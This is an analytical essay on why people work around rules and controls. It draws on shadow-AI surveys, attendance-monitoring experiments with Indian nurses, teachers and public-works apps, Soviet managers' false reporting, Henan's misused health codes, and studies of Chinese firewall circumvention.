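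When a rule takes too much effort to follow, people can still do their jobs, but slowly. Tightening the rule will make some people comply, but they will get less done, and if the compliance budget idea is right, they may also become careless about other rules. An organization can test whether effort is the reason for a workaround by making compliance easier without changing the penalties or checks. For example, a hospital could let staff on one ward log in by tapping a badge and keep passwords on a similar ward. If login sharing falls only on the ward with badges, effort was probably the reason.

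Some people break a rule because they think it is wrong or pointless. In one hospital where staff watched intensive-care patients by camera from a distant station, nurses covered the camera while they bathed a patient, although leaving it uncovered would have taken no effort. Under stricter monitoring, these people may comply only while someone is watching, or may start an open dispute. The assessor can look for people who keep breaking the rule when compliance is easy, and who defend what they do once they can speak safely. The organisation then has to persuade them or change the rule.

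Private gain is the cause of workarounds that managers tend to fear most and that tighter controls are most likely to stop. A clerk who borrows a login to read a neighbour's medical record may stop if the hospital starts checking who opened which file. But the clerk may instead hide it better, so a fall in recorded violations does not prove that the checks worked. To test for private gain, the assessor can compare each act with the person's assigned work. A nurse who borrows a login to open her own patients' charts is doing her job, unlike the clerk. The assessor can also find out who else knows, since staff often teach each other workarounds that help with the work but have good reason to hide private gain from colleagues as well as managers.

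When a workaround has several causes, the order of the tests matters. Suppose staff on a ward share logins 100 times a week. Tap-in badges reduce this to 30, and random audits then reduce it to 10. The effort of logging in probably explains the first 70, and a willingness to take risks the next 20. The last 10 may involve staff who have no account, which an assessor could check by watching them. If the hospital had started with the audits, it might also have got down to 10, but it would not have learned that most of the sharing was to save effort, and staff would still be losing time to the old login.

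### Unapproved AI at work

**Shadow AI**, the use of AI tools by employees without their employer's approval, is a good current test of these distinctions. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries and found that 58% intentionally used AI at work. According to further results from the survey quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), 70% used free public tools, 42% used tools their employer provided, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use of it.

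The shares for public and employer tools add up to 112%, so at least 12% used both. Having an official tool did not stop those workers from using public ones. The 44% is a share of people, not acts, so it cannot serve as W.

Many other workers may have no rule to break, or may not know of one. In *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of ChatGPT at work, 121 of 224 participants belonged to organisations with no policy on it. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) asked 65 people in a software organisation whether they knew of an AI policy. Forty-one did not, 18 knew of one but were unclear about the details, and six said they knew and followed it. These answers do not establish whether a policy existed, but an employer who gets similar ones should publish a clear rule before spending money on detection.

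Doctors can also use unauthorised tools without realising it. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) explains that EU law requires AI tools to be formally assessed before clinical use, and that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT have not been. A Swedish doctor who asks ChatGPT about a diagnosis is therefore using an unauthorised tool, even if the hospital has never mentioned AI. *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* (Rader and Brownstein, 2026) comments that doctors are adopting these tools faster than health systems can evaluate them. If so, faster evaluation might reduce unapproved use more than another warning would.

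In Britain, *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* surveyed 1,005 family doctors. A quarter used generative AI in their clinical work, and 71% of those users said it reduced their workload, which fits the explanation that people do it to save effort. Most respondents (85%) said their employer had neither encouraged nor discouraged it. The 35 who reported a ban also reported higher use than the others. That group is small, and employers may be more likely to ban AI where staff already use it heavily, so the result doesn't establish that bans increase use.

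In interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), five of the eight participants whose employers prohibited generative AI said they used it covertly. One described the choice as using it secretly or being slower than colleagues. Another tried to use it only when "absolutely forced", and gave the example of pressing a series of buttons to find a chat message while everyone in a meeting waited.

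The ban burdens these workers more than their sighted colleagues, and in some situations it nearly prevents them from doing their jobs. Three participants used AI on their own laptops and kept it off company machines, so even tighter monitoring of company devices would show full compliance.

It is harder to tell why the 61% avoided revealing their AI use. Some may be passing off the AI's work as their own, which would be a private gain, but others may fear punishment or worry about seeming lazy. An employer could learn more by offering an approved tool of similar quality and saying plainly that staff may use it. People who switch to it and talk about it openly probably needed only a tool they were allowed to use, while those who still hide their use have some other reason.

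## Finding out who lets it happen

In the Dutch hospital that Boonstra and colleagues studied, five members of the support team said that staff shared logins, and the sharing continued. Workarounds often last because a go-between who could stop or report them lets them go on. Economists treat this as a **principal–agent problem**, the difficulty of getting people who act on your behalf to do what you want when their interests differ from yours. A common remedy is better monitoring, on the theory that people will do their jobs if the person in charge can see whether they do. Three field experiments in India tried this on teachers and health workers who were often absent, and only one produced a large, lasting gain.

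### Three attendance experiments

Government nurses in Udaipur, a rural district of Rajasthan, run small health posts that are supposed to open six days a week. When surveyors visited the posts weekly for over a year, they found them closed 56% of the time. In *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) tested a remedy that the district administration had agreed with Seva Mandir, a local charity. Nurses had to stamp a register on the wall three times a day with a tamper-resistant machine that printed the date and time. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and would be suspended after a second such month.

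The researchers randomly chose 33 single-nurse posts for monitoring on Mondays and kept 39 for comparison. Other posts had a second nurse on a yearly contract. Seva Mandir monitored that nurse three days a week at 16 posts, with 12 more for comparison. Field officers also made unannounced visits, so the results did not depend on the stamps.

From May to October 2006, visitors found the nurse present on 59% of Monday checks at the monitored single-nurse posts and 30% at the others. From November to the following June, the figure was 43% in both groups. By July 2007 it had fallen to about 25% for the monitored nurses, below the roughly 35% for the unmonitored ones. The early Monday gap is based on few visits, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 57 percentage points. Across all days of the week the gap was 24 points, with a smaller margin of error, so the early improvement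 was probably real.

The official attendance records showed how it disappeared. In February 2006 they listed the second nurses as present for all or part of the day on about 55% of monitored days, absent on almost 20% and excused on about 17%. As these nurses stopped coming, their excused days and days lost to "machine problems" rose, but their recorded absences did not. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp until Seva Mandir's staff could meet her to repair it, so staying away kept her unmonitored for longer.

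A nurse could break a machine on her own, but she needed her supervisors' cooperation to get a day excused. They either sent her on unchecked field work or accepted her word that she had done some. Official meetings had not become more frequent, and the new excuses were mostly for "surveys" and "immunization work" in the villages, where nobody could check. The supervisors refused to show the researchers their own list of excused days. Seva Mandir sent graphs of the rising exemptions to the district's chief medical officer, who let the exemptions continue.

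Banerjee and colleagues infer that the health officials, who had to deal with the angry nurses, used exemptions to satisfy them without cancelling the scheme. The officials could hardly have refused the scheme, because the head of the district had proposed it, and cancelling it would have been embarrassing, since it asked nurses to turn up only half the time. The exemptions complied with the rules on paper, so the head of the district had no grounds to discipline anybody. Villagers did not press for more, perhaps because they had given up on the posts. Even when a post was open, visitors found fewer than one patient there on average.

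Seva Mandir had done better with its own village schools. *Monitoring Works*, by Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, describes how it gave cameras to teachers at 57 schools chosen at random from 113. Each teacher had a picture taken with the pupils at the start and end of the day, stamped with the date and time. Teachers ordinarily earned 1,000 rupees a month, about $22, for 21 days of teaching, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India*. In the camera schools they got a guaranteed 500 rupees, plus 50 for each day beyond the tenth. Absence was 21% in these schools and 42% in the others, and the difference lasted for more than two years. The study appeared in a journal in 2012 as *Incentives Work*, a better title because the researchers found that teachers responded strongly to the money.

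In the third experiment, reported in *The devil is in the details* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2017), the state government of Karnataka piloted fingerprint scanning at 140 health centres, chosen at random from 322. Staff scanned a thumb when they arrived and left, and a phone sent the scans to the state capital. The government planned to deduct unauthorised absences from staff's leave, some of which they could otherwise exchange for cash.

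Over seven rounds of unannounced checks in 2011 and 2012, presence among nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists was about 7 percentage points higher than the 40% in the comparison centres. Doctors' presence, at 31%, did not detectably change. The gain was fairly steady for ten months and then seemed to shrink as the pilot wound down.

Hardly anybody lost leave. Doctors could excuse themselves for up to five days a month, and the sub-district officers above them approved almost every further request. To deduct a day of the leave that staff could cash in, an officer had to give written notice, wait for a reply and send a reasoned request to a director outside the programme, who would pass it to the state's accountants. The officers never seriously tried to do this. They also had a reason to be lenient with doctors, because doctors could often earn more in private practice and a fifth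 of the centres already had a vacant doctor's post. The officers said they expected a doctor to be present 16 days a month, and a nurse 23 or 24.

Karnataka's officials wanted doctors to attend but didn't want them to resign, and they argued among themselves about how strict to be. They ended up allowing doctors more excused days than nurses. Their conflicting aims don't fit a principal–agent model, in which the principal knows what it wants.

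Recording had some effect on junior staff even without penalties. Nurses told the researchers they had started taking earlier buses. But the chance of finding at least one doctor or nurse at a centre did not measurably change, which suggests that nurses mostly added hours when the doctor was there to notice. The rate of low birth weight in the monitored areas also fell by 4.6 percentage points from 17.7%, though the evidence is statistically weak.

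Karnataka ended the programme instead of extending it across the state. *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that evaluated the programme, says it ended because it did not raise attendance, either among doctors or overall. That is right about the doctors, but the paper reports a 3.4-point gain for all staff together.

The comparison groups make it possible to put the three results on one scale. If their absence rate stands for N, and the monitored group's for W, the share of absences that each scheme prevented is 1 − W/N:

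| Study and group | Present without monitoring | Present with monitoring | Absences prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues, single nurses on Mondays, first six months | 30% | 59% | 41% |
| The same nurses, next eight months | 43% | 43% | 0% |
| Duflo and colleagues, teachers | 58% | 79% | 50% |
| Dhaliwal and Hanna, nurses, technicians and pharmacists | 40% | 47% | 12% |
| Dhaliwal and Hanna, doctors | 31% | 32% | 2%, indistinguishable from zero |

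These figures leave out c, the share of remaining absences that someone acts on. Including it would widen the gap between the schemes, because most absences automatically cost a teacher 50 rupees, while c was close to zero in Karnataka.

### What separates success from failure

Seva Mandir monitored both the teachers and the nurses with similar date-stamping technology, so the quality of the recording can't explain much of the difference. At the schools, the charity checked the photographs itself and paid the teachers by a formula based on attendance. At the health posts, it gave its records to officials, who could excuse an absence and had to deal with the consequences if they didn't.

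The teachers may also have been easier to control. They worked on short contracts, had little political power, and knew that plenty of qualified people wanted their jobs. But the second nurses in Udaipur were also on yearly contracts. Their less secure jobs may explain why monitoring raised their attendance for longer than that of the permanent nurses, but their gain eventually fell to roughly zero as well.

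The size of a programme may matter too. The camera programme covered about 60 one-teacher schools, few enough for one office to run. Dhaliwal and Hanna note that when Seva Mandir extended it to the remaining schools, it had to hand the administration to regional staff, who could then have become go-betweens themselves.

Some monitoring works in health care. *Biometric Tracking, Healthcare Provision, and Data Quality* reports that fingerprint devices at tuberculosis centres in Indian slums increased health workers' attendance and effort and reduced forged data. Patients at these centres were 25% less likely to interrupt their treatment. The devices also showed workers which patients had missed a dose, so they helped the workers as well as monitoring them. A charity, Operation ASHA, ran the centres, which fits the pattern from the schools.

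J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* goes further than its evidence in concluding that supervisors quickly undermine incentives if they have "any discretion" over applying them. A nurse who is vaccinating children in a village needs someone to excuse her from the register. In Udaipur, supervisors who excused nurses gained nothing from refusing, and nobody above them checked whether the vaccinations had happened. An outside check on a random tenth of excused days might have preserved the scheme without keeping nurses from working in the villages, though nobody tried it.

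### India's attendance app for public works

India has since introduced a similar system on a far larger scale. Its rural employment guarantee pays villagers a daily wage for public works. Since January 2023, supervisors on nearly all of these works have had to record attendance with a phone app, the National Mobile Monitoring System. They must take two photographs of the workers each day, stamped with the time and location.

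On 8 July 2025 the rural development ministry wrote to the states about "misuse and manipulation" of the app. Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* lists what the ministry had found:

- photographs that had nothing to do with the work
- photographs of older photographs, instead of live pictures
- a different number of workers in the picture than in the record
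- a different mix of men and women
- the same picture on several attendance rolls
- morning and afternoon pictures that did not match
- no afternoon picture at all

The app was supposed to block a new day's attendance if the previous afternoon's photograph was missing. Users got around this by uninstalling and reinstalling the app.

The ministry ordered manual checks of the pictures and required states to set up monitoring cells at state, district and block (sub-district) level, staffed with existing employees. According to SuperKalam, an exam-coaching site, the quotas were every picture at village level, 20% at block level, 10% at district level and 5% at state level. The ministry also planned to pay workers for half a day if only one photograph arrived, and nothing if none did.

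Checking every picture is feasible. Government figures for October 2026 in IANS's *10.88 crore active workers registered under 'VB-G RAM G' scheme* (2026) show about 2 million active worksites and 231,000 village councils. If every site uploads one pair of photographs a day, that is about 17 pictures per council, which a village official could look at in half an hour. But the check will find very little if that official helped to invent the workers or has to live next door to the supervisor who did.

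False pictures can also have innocent causes. The Wire's *Two Photos or No Pay* recounts complaints from unions and researchers that the app was buggy and shut workers out. A supervisor might upload an old photograph to claim wages for people who do not exist, or because the app failed on a day when 30 real people dug a pond. In its letter, the ministry treated every such upload as misuse. The planned pay rule would also penalise the wrong person, since the worker would lose half a day's wage if the supervisor failed to take the second picture.

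Three weeks after the letter, a member of parliament asked about discrepancies between the app and the paper rolls. A junior minister answered in the Ministry of Rural Development's *Discrepancies in NMMS App* (2025) that there were "no reported cases". The answer and the letter can both be true, because a supervisor who enters the same invented names in the app and on paper creates no discrepancy, and officials who find a discrepancy may not report it.

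The minister added that 95.59% of attendance that year had gone through the app. This figure measures how widely supervisors use the app, and it includes attendance recorded with a photograph of a photograph. The minister also said that the power to exempt a worksite from the app had moved from district to block officials. This probably helps workers whose supervisor has no signal, because the official who can grant an exemption is now closer. It also gives more people the power that the health supervisors in Udaipur misused, and those people are closer to anyone who wants a favour.

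A new scheme, VB-G RAM G, replaced the employment guarantee on 1 July 2026 and had 108.8 million active workers by late September, according to IANS's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026). The new scheme kept the app. Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026) reports that the government also plans to use AI to flag possible irregularities, with people making the final decisions.

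On 23 October 2026 the rural development minister launched a new version of the app, built with help from the engineering institute IIT Madras. According to the Hindi newspaper Nai Dunia (2026), the app uses AI to verify workers' faces, checks that the camera is pointing at a live person, works offline, and has an alternative procedure for elderly and disabled workers. Workers are paid only after software has checked for duplicate photographs and officials have entered measurements of the finished work in an electronic book.

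The live-person test should make photographs of photographs much harder to use, and the duplicate search should catch pictures that appear on several rolls. Neither can detect a worker who poses for the morning picture, goes home, and returns for the afternoon one. Measuring the finished work could reveal this, but only if the measurer is honest. Go-betweens also take the reference photographs. The Statesman's *Centre pushes e-KYC to boost transparency in MGNREGA* explains that under the old scheme supervisors or village officials photographed each worker for matching against Aadhaar, the national identity database. The match should stop them from enrolling an invented person, but not from enrolling a real neighbour who never intends to work. The new version is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

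### Why Soviet managers needed false reports

The exemptions in Udaipur mostly spared nurses and their supervisors trouble. In the Soviet economy, similar collusion also kept factories running. In *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), the economist Joseph Berliner used the Soviet press and interviews with refugees who had worked in Soviet industry to describe how this worked.

A manager whose factory just missed its output target could lose the whole bonus. Supplies often came late or not at all, which the manager could not control. A factory that greatly exceeded its target could expect a higher one the next year. A sensible manager therefore asked for more materials than the factory needed, understated what it could produce, and kept a hidden reserve.

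Suppose the monthly target is 1,000 tonnes. In a good month the factory makes 1,100 tonnes, and the manager reports 1,010 and hides 90. The next month steel arrives late and the factory makes only 950. The manager adds 50 tonnes from the hidden stock and reports 1,000. Officials in Moscow see a factory that always just meets its plan, so they don't know that it could produce more or that its steel supply is unreliable.

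When the reserve ran out, a manager could report unfinished goods as finished, or send a *tolkach*, a "pusher", to obtain supplies through persuasion, gifts and favours. The plan made no provision for pushers, and the authorities repeatedly condemned them. But a factory that relied only on official deliveries might have had to stop work.

Ministry officials and local party secretaries were supposed to catch these practices. But they were also responsible for their factories meeting the plan, so exposing a manager would have damaged their own results. More inspectors would not have helped if they too had depended on the same figures. The refugees Berliner interviewed had mostly known Soviet industry around the Second World War, and people who flee a country may remember it harshly. Their accounts are better evidence of how the practices worked than of how common they were.

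Favours were just as important outside the factory. In *Russia's Economy of Favours* (1998), Alena Ledeneva studied **blat**, the use of personal contacts to obtain scarce goods and services or get round official procedures. A shop manager might put aside good meat for a doctor, who would later find a hospital bed for the manager's mother. They exchanged access to things that belonged to the state, and neither paid a bribe in the ordinary sense.

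Ledeneva argued that blat both undermined the Soviet system and sustained it. It diverted goods from the people the plan meant them for and taught everyone that contacts mattered more than rules. But it also made shortages bearable and let people get what the official economy failed to deliver, so the plan could survive its mistakes. Scott's point about work-to-rule strikes also applies here.

Her interviews also show why such practices are hard to count. People tended to describe their own exchanges as helping a friend, and other people's as blat. A survey that asked Soviet citizens whether they used blat would have missed many people who did.

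### Officials who use the system for themselves

Go-betweens can also make a control do more than its designers intended. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese cities used phone apps that gave each resident a coloured health code. A green code let a person travel and enter buildings, while a red one could mean quarantine. In spring 2022 several small banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Many depositors who tried to travel to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money found that their codes had turned red, although they had no known exposure to the virus.

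The city's disciplinary authorities later reported that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors without authorisation. The authorities punished five officials, including a senior one in the city's pandemic command. The software had followed its operators' instructions, and a few people with access had used a disease control as a way of stopping a protest.

The formula for reach would not capture this misuse at all, because the health code's rules did not forbid asking a bank for one's savings. An assessor could have found that the code kept nearly every infected person off the trains without noticing that local officials could use it to confine anyone they liked. The depositors exposed the misuse by comparing codes and complaining publicly, which would have been much harder for ten unconnected targets.

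County governments in China use informal arrangements to extend their control over online speech. They have little formal authority over the large internet platforms that carry complaints about them. *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?*, a 2024 article in The China Quarterly, examines how they censor anyway. A list of formal censorship orders would therefore understate how much these governments can suppress.

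Wider censorship can also work against the central government. A county leader's superiors may want to see a post about that leader's corruption. If the county gets the post removed, censorship has reached further into society, but the centre knows less about its own officials.

### What to ask about go-betweens

**Who can grant exceptions?** The assessor should list everyone who can excuse, override, edit or delay, including people who can do so by failing to repair a machine. The assessor should then compare the number of exceptions with an independent measure of the behaviour. In Udaipur, recorded absences stayed flat while unannounced visits found fewer nurses at work, and a growing number of excused days explained the difference. A rise in exceptions soon after a control starts is a reason to examine a sample of them, though some will be legitimate.

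**Who is judged by the numbers?** Soviet ministries and factory managers both needed the plan to look fulfilled, so neither had much reason to correct a false report. If a district's reputation depends on its attendance figures, the district should not be the only one to check them. In Karnataka, by contrast, sub-district officers ranked their health centres in an order unrelated to actual attendance, so better attendance data had little chance of changing how they treated the staff.

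**Who gains if the record is false?** The answer may differ at each level. In a public works scheme, a supervisor might collect an invented worker's wages, a village official might get a share, and a district might appear to have created more jobs. Sometimes people gain only by not having to confront a colleague or lose a doctor who is hard to replace. The assessor should also look for someone who is harmed by the false record and able to discover it. Henan's depositors knew at once that their codes were wrong, while villagers in Udaipur had mostly stopped going to the health posts and had little reason to notice whether the nurse was there.

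## Testing whether a control with gaps still works

Most people may never use a way around a control, even if it is cheap and well known. China's internet censorship is the best-studied example. A set of filters known as the Great Firewall stops people in mainland China from opening many foreign websites, but a VPN can get past it. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports that such tools cost between nothing and $25 a month in 2015, and that no Chinese law explicitly regulated them. Yet it cites a 2010 estimate that only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one.

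Twitter, which China has blocked since 2009, gives a rough idea of the firewall's reach. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) estimates from location-tagged posts that about 160,000 people a day tweeted from the mainland in 2014, or 0.026% of its internet users. In Hong Kong, which is outside the firewall, the share was 1.7%, about 65 times as high. If mainlanders would have tweeted at Hong Kong's rate without the block, and nobody punished those who got round it, reach was 1 − 1/65, or about 98%. Hong Kong is more international, so this probably overstates how many mainlanders would have tweeted. But even if the mainland's rate without the block were a tenth of Hong Kong's, reach would be about 85%.

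Whether 85% is enough depends on the purpose of the control. A government that wants to keep most people from hearing about a protest can still succeed if 160,000 people hear about it. A hospital that wants to keep a celebrity's medical record private has failed if one person uses a borrowed login to leak it to a newspaper.

### Fear, friction and flooding

In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts gave the best-known explanation of why a government might tolerate a leaky firewall. She distinguishes three ways to censor. Fear means threatening to punish people who spread or read forbidden material. Friction means making the material take more time or money to reach. Flooding means publishing so much other content that unwelcome news is hard to find or easy to ignore.

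Threats deter only people who know about them, and those people also learn that the censor has something to hide. In an interview with the Asia Experts Forum (2020), Roberts said that the Chinese government uses fear particularly against journalists and prominent social media users. Most other people encounter friction and flooding, which can steer them elsewhere without their noticing. Someone who waits 20 seconds for a foreign page to load may blame the connection and open a Chinese site instead.

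On this account, censorship works like a tax on information. A small delay or fee can be enough because most readers are impatient and care little about any particular piece of political news. Suppose 1,000 people would read an article if it opened at once, but 950 give up when opening it takes ten minutes and a few dollars. A perfect block would stop only the remaining 50, who are the most likely to be angry about the block. It would also cut off companies that need foreign websites to do business.

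Roberts therefore regards the gaps as part of the system's design. The main rival explanation is that the government can't close them, but Chen and Yang report that the authorities temporarily shut off some of the cheaper tools during sensitive periods such as the annual meeting of the legislature. Disrupting some tools for a fortnight doesn't prove that the authorities could block all of them permanently, but it suggests they were holding back for the rest of the year.

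A gap can even help a government. East Germany let its citizens buy antennas that picked up West German television. Chen and Yang cite a 2009 study that found watching the broadcasts made East Germans more supportive of their own regime.

If friction alone keeps people inside the firewall, they should start reading foreign news once somebody removes that friction. If they don't, something else is also keeping them inside.

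### Free access for students in Beijing

Chen and Yang ran that test. In November 2015 they recruited undergraduates at two Beijing universities, one of them among the most elite and liberal in China. They told the students that the study was about beliefs and attitudes in an age of globalisation, and did not mention censorship. They set aside the 331 students who already used a tool to get round the firewall, and randomly divided the others into four groups:

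| Group | Free access | Encouragement | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | 185 |
| Encouragement only | No | Yes | 328 |
| Access only | Yes | No | 313 |
| Access and encouragement | Yes | Yes | 650 |

Students given access received a free 18-month subscription to a fast, reliable service that took less than a minute to set up. They knew that it logged their browsing under a participant number instead of a name. The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two months, students received newsletters about blocked foreign news sites and how their reporting differed from China's. They then received four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a right answer that they could find within a couple of minutes on the front page of the New York Times' Chinese edition.

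Summaries differ on the size of the study. Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views* gives 1,800 students, while *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, from SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford, gives roughly 1,400. In the paper, 1,807 students completed the first survey and 1,372 the last, and both figures include existing users. The researchers randomly assigned 1,476 students, although their introduction gives 1,800.

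Only 55% of the students who were given free access and nothing else ever activated it. The researchers also sent out 100 subscriptions to a Chinese video-streaming service as prizes in the same way, and 86% of the winners activated theirs within a week, so the students hadn't just overlooked the offer of access. About 27% of those who activated the access tool made little use of it. Among the active users, fewer than 5% visited foreign news sites more than twice a week. So of every 100 students offered free access, about 40 used it actively and at most two regularly read foreign news.

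The active users in this group spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Chen and Yang couldn't see what the users looked at there, so they may have missed some political reading. But total browsing time did not rise when sensitive stories broke.

The newsletters made no visible difference to what students read, but the quizzes did. While the quizzes ran, students in the group with both access and encouragement who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the Chinese New York Times. They kept reading after the payments stopped, and in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about hidden offshore wealth, they read for more than twice as long as usual. At the end of the 18 months, the researchers offered to renew the service for $4.50 a month. About 23% of this group paid, compared with fewer than 1% of the control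 group. The share rises to 52% if it includes students who only said they planned to buy another tool.

Fear does not explain the original lack of interest very well, since a payment of $2.50 would hardly persuade someone who expected trouble with the police. Most of the students also used the logged service to view pornography at least once. Chen and Yang also used a list experiment to estimate how many students did not completely trust the central government. The estimate was 69.7%, compared with 68.9% when students were asked directly. The list estimate is noisy, so up to 8 or 9% of students could still have been hiding their distrust, but most seem to have answered frankly.

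Nearly all the students also knew about censorship, with fewer than 1% saying they hadn't. Chen and Yang think the students underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news and corrected this once they had read some. Habit may also have played a part, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### What changed, and how little it spread

In the final survey, students who had received both access and encouragement correctly answered 0.9 more of the seven questions about recent censored events than those who had received neither. They did no better on events that Chinese media had covered. They were 42% more likely to have heard of protests in Greater China, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014. Almost nobody claimed to have heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", which the researchers had made up to detect bluffing.

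Students who got both the encouragement and the access rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower on a ten-point scale than the other students did. They expected the Chinese economy to grow by 5.9% in 2017, about 0.9 points less than the others expected. The share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher than the 21% among the others. They were no more likely to report joining protests or voting in local elections. Some of their beliefs became less accurate, such as their forecast of American growth, which was too high. Students who got the encouragement without the access barely differed from the control group, so the newsletters and payments alone can't account for these changes.

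The information did not spread far. Students lived four to a room, and when one of them read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Harvard students passed on politically neutral information at a similar rate in another experiment, so caution about politics may not be the main obstacle. Students also can't ask about an event they don't know has happened. Those who already used tools to get around censorship tended to live together. Three-quarters of them had a roommate who used one, compared with about a quarter of other students, so much of what they passed on went to people who could have read it themselves.

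Chen and Yang used these results to simulate what would happen if every student had free access. The share who knew about the Panama Papers would rise by only 3 percentage points. If everyone also received the encouragement, it would rise by another 30, to 98%. The 98% estimate is probably too high for ordinary news, because the Panama Papers were one of the biggest stories of the period and the simulation assumes that the government would not react to every student reading the New York Times.

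The experiment's results may not hold for China as a whole because the participants were elite students. Such students are more curious and better with technology than most people, so other citizens might make even less use of free access. But the effects of reading were larger among students from poorer families and among those who had known less to begin with, so other citizens might change their minds more if they did read. The fieldwork also ended in April 2017, and the government has since made the tools harder to get.

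### When Instagram disappeared

On 29 September 2014, the third day of large protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram, which had millions of users on the mainland. Hobbs and Roberts collected public posts tagged with a location in mainland China from before and after the block. The number of different users in their sample fell from 6,368 a day to 3,376. About 53% had therefore found a way round the block, so its reach was about 47%. The same firewall's reach against Twitter that year was perhaps 98%.

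Instagram users, by contrast, were losing something they already had. One evasion app rose from 1,229th among iPhone downloads in China the day before the block to sixth the next day. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people got past the firewall to stay on Instagram. The range is wide because it depends on guesses about how many users post every day and tag their location. Those who stayed had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left, so they had more to lose.

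A tool that opens Instagram also opens everything else the firewall blocks. New Twitter accounts from the mainland rose by more than 600% that day, and almost 80% of the first accounts these newcomers followed were in entertainment, the arts or sport. At first they posted about Hong Kong's politics less than established users did, but by their second day they were posting about it roughly as often. Views of blocked pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia also jumped, including pages on the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989 and the list of websites China blocks. Hobbs and Roberts call this a **gateway effect**, in which people learn a workaround to keep using something ordinary and then come across political material.

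The protests themselves are a poor explanation for the rise in Twitter use. Sign-ups did not rise noticeably during the first two days of protest, and Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong, where people were protesting but Instagram was not blocked. Anger at the censorship is also a poor explanation, because it should have made Instagram more popular, but Instagram use fell by half.

The effect weakened but lasted. When the dissident and Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, Hobbs and Roberts checked when the people tweeting about his death in Chinese had joined Twitter. About three times as many had joined in the week of the Instagram block as in a normal week in the summer of 2014. But total sign-ups that week were about six times higher than usual, so people who joined then were only about half as likely to be discussing Liu three years later as people who joined in a normal week.

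The block may still have served its immediate purpose. If the government wanted to keep pictures of police firing tear gas off people's phones, halving the audience within a day helped. But the block also left millions of people with a tool that got around all the older blocks. From November 2014 users reported growing trouble with VPNs, and in January 2015 the government reportedly upgraded the firewall.

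### The Covid crisis

A little over five years later, there was a similar surge that no new block had triggered. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) covers the weeks after 23 January 2020, when the authorities locked down Wuhan. People were frightened, stuck at home, and had reason to think that official news had been slow. The number of people posting on Twitter in Chinese from the mainland rose by about 40% straight after the lockdown and stayed about 10% above its old level in the longer term. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, the number doubled and was still twice its old level 30 days later.

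Many of these users went on to read about more than the virus. Compared with users in Hong Kong, mainlanders disproportionately began to follow foreign news agencies, independent Chinese journalists and activists. They showed no similar increase in interest in entertainers. A year later, 88 to 90% of the new followers still followed these political accounts.

On Chinese-language Wikipedia, views of pages about past leaders such as Mao Zedong rose 42% more than views of the site as a whole. The researchers looked for the same pattern in languages whose main countries had early outbreaks but did not block Wikipedia. Views of past leaders fell relative to other pages in Persian and Russian but rose by 21% in German and 17% in Italian, so part of the Chinese increase may reflect how people anywhere behave during a lockdown. The language of a page also doesn't reliably show where its readers live.

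Chang and colleagues estimate that there were about 320,000 new Twitter users. This was less than 0.05% of China's more than 700 million internet users, so the firewall's overall reach hardly changed. But the crisis did enlarge the audience for particular critics. By the end of the lockdown, independent journalists and political bloggers had gained over three times as many new mainland followers as they would have otherwise. Nobody knows how this affected opinion of the government, since the same foreign media also carried plenty of bad news about how other countries were handling the virus.

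### When friction holds

Friction is enough to keep people out when they don't much want what is behind it, and some don't know that anything is there. ChinaFile's *Evading the Locknet* cites a 2015 survey in which about a fifth of Chinese internet users did not know that sites such as Google were inaccessible. The students in Beijing knew, but most saw no reason to look. The human rights group HRIC (2026) reported that when a video about the 1989 protest movement went viral, many young Chinese were surprised to learn how large the movement had been.

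Good substitutes for blocked services keep demand for workarounds low. People in mainland China who can't use WhatsApp or Twitter have WeChat and Weibo, where their friends and family already are. Iran blocks many of the same foreign services, but many Iranians already depended on Telegram and Instagram when the authorities blocked them. *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026), a study of Iranian app stores, reports that more than 80% of Iranians use VPNs. Tom's Guide's *80% of Iranians are using VPNs to access the internet* describes a December 2024 survey by the Iranian parliament's research centre, in which about 80% of those who answered the question used a VPN. Of the 1,100 participants, 186 did not answer it, and even if none of them used a VPN, the share would still be about 66%.

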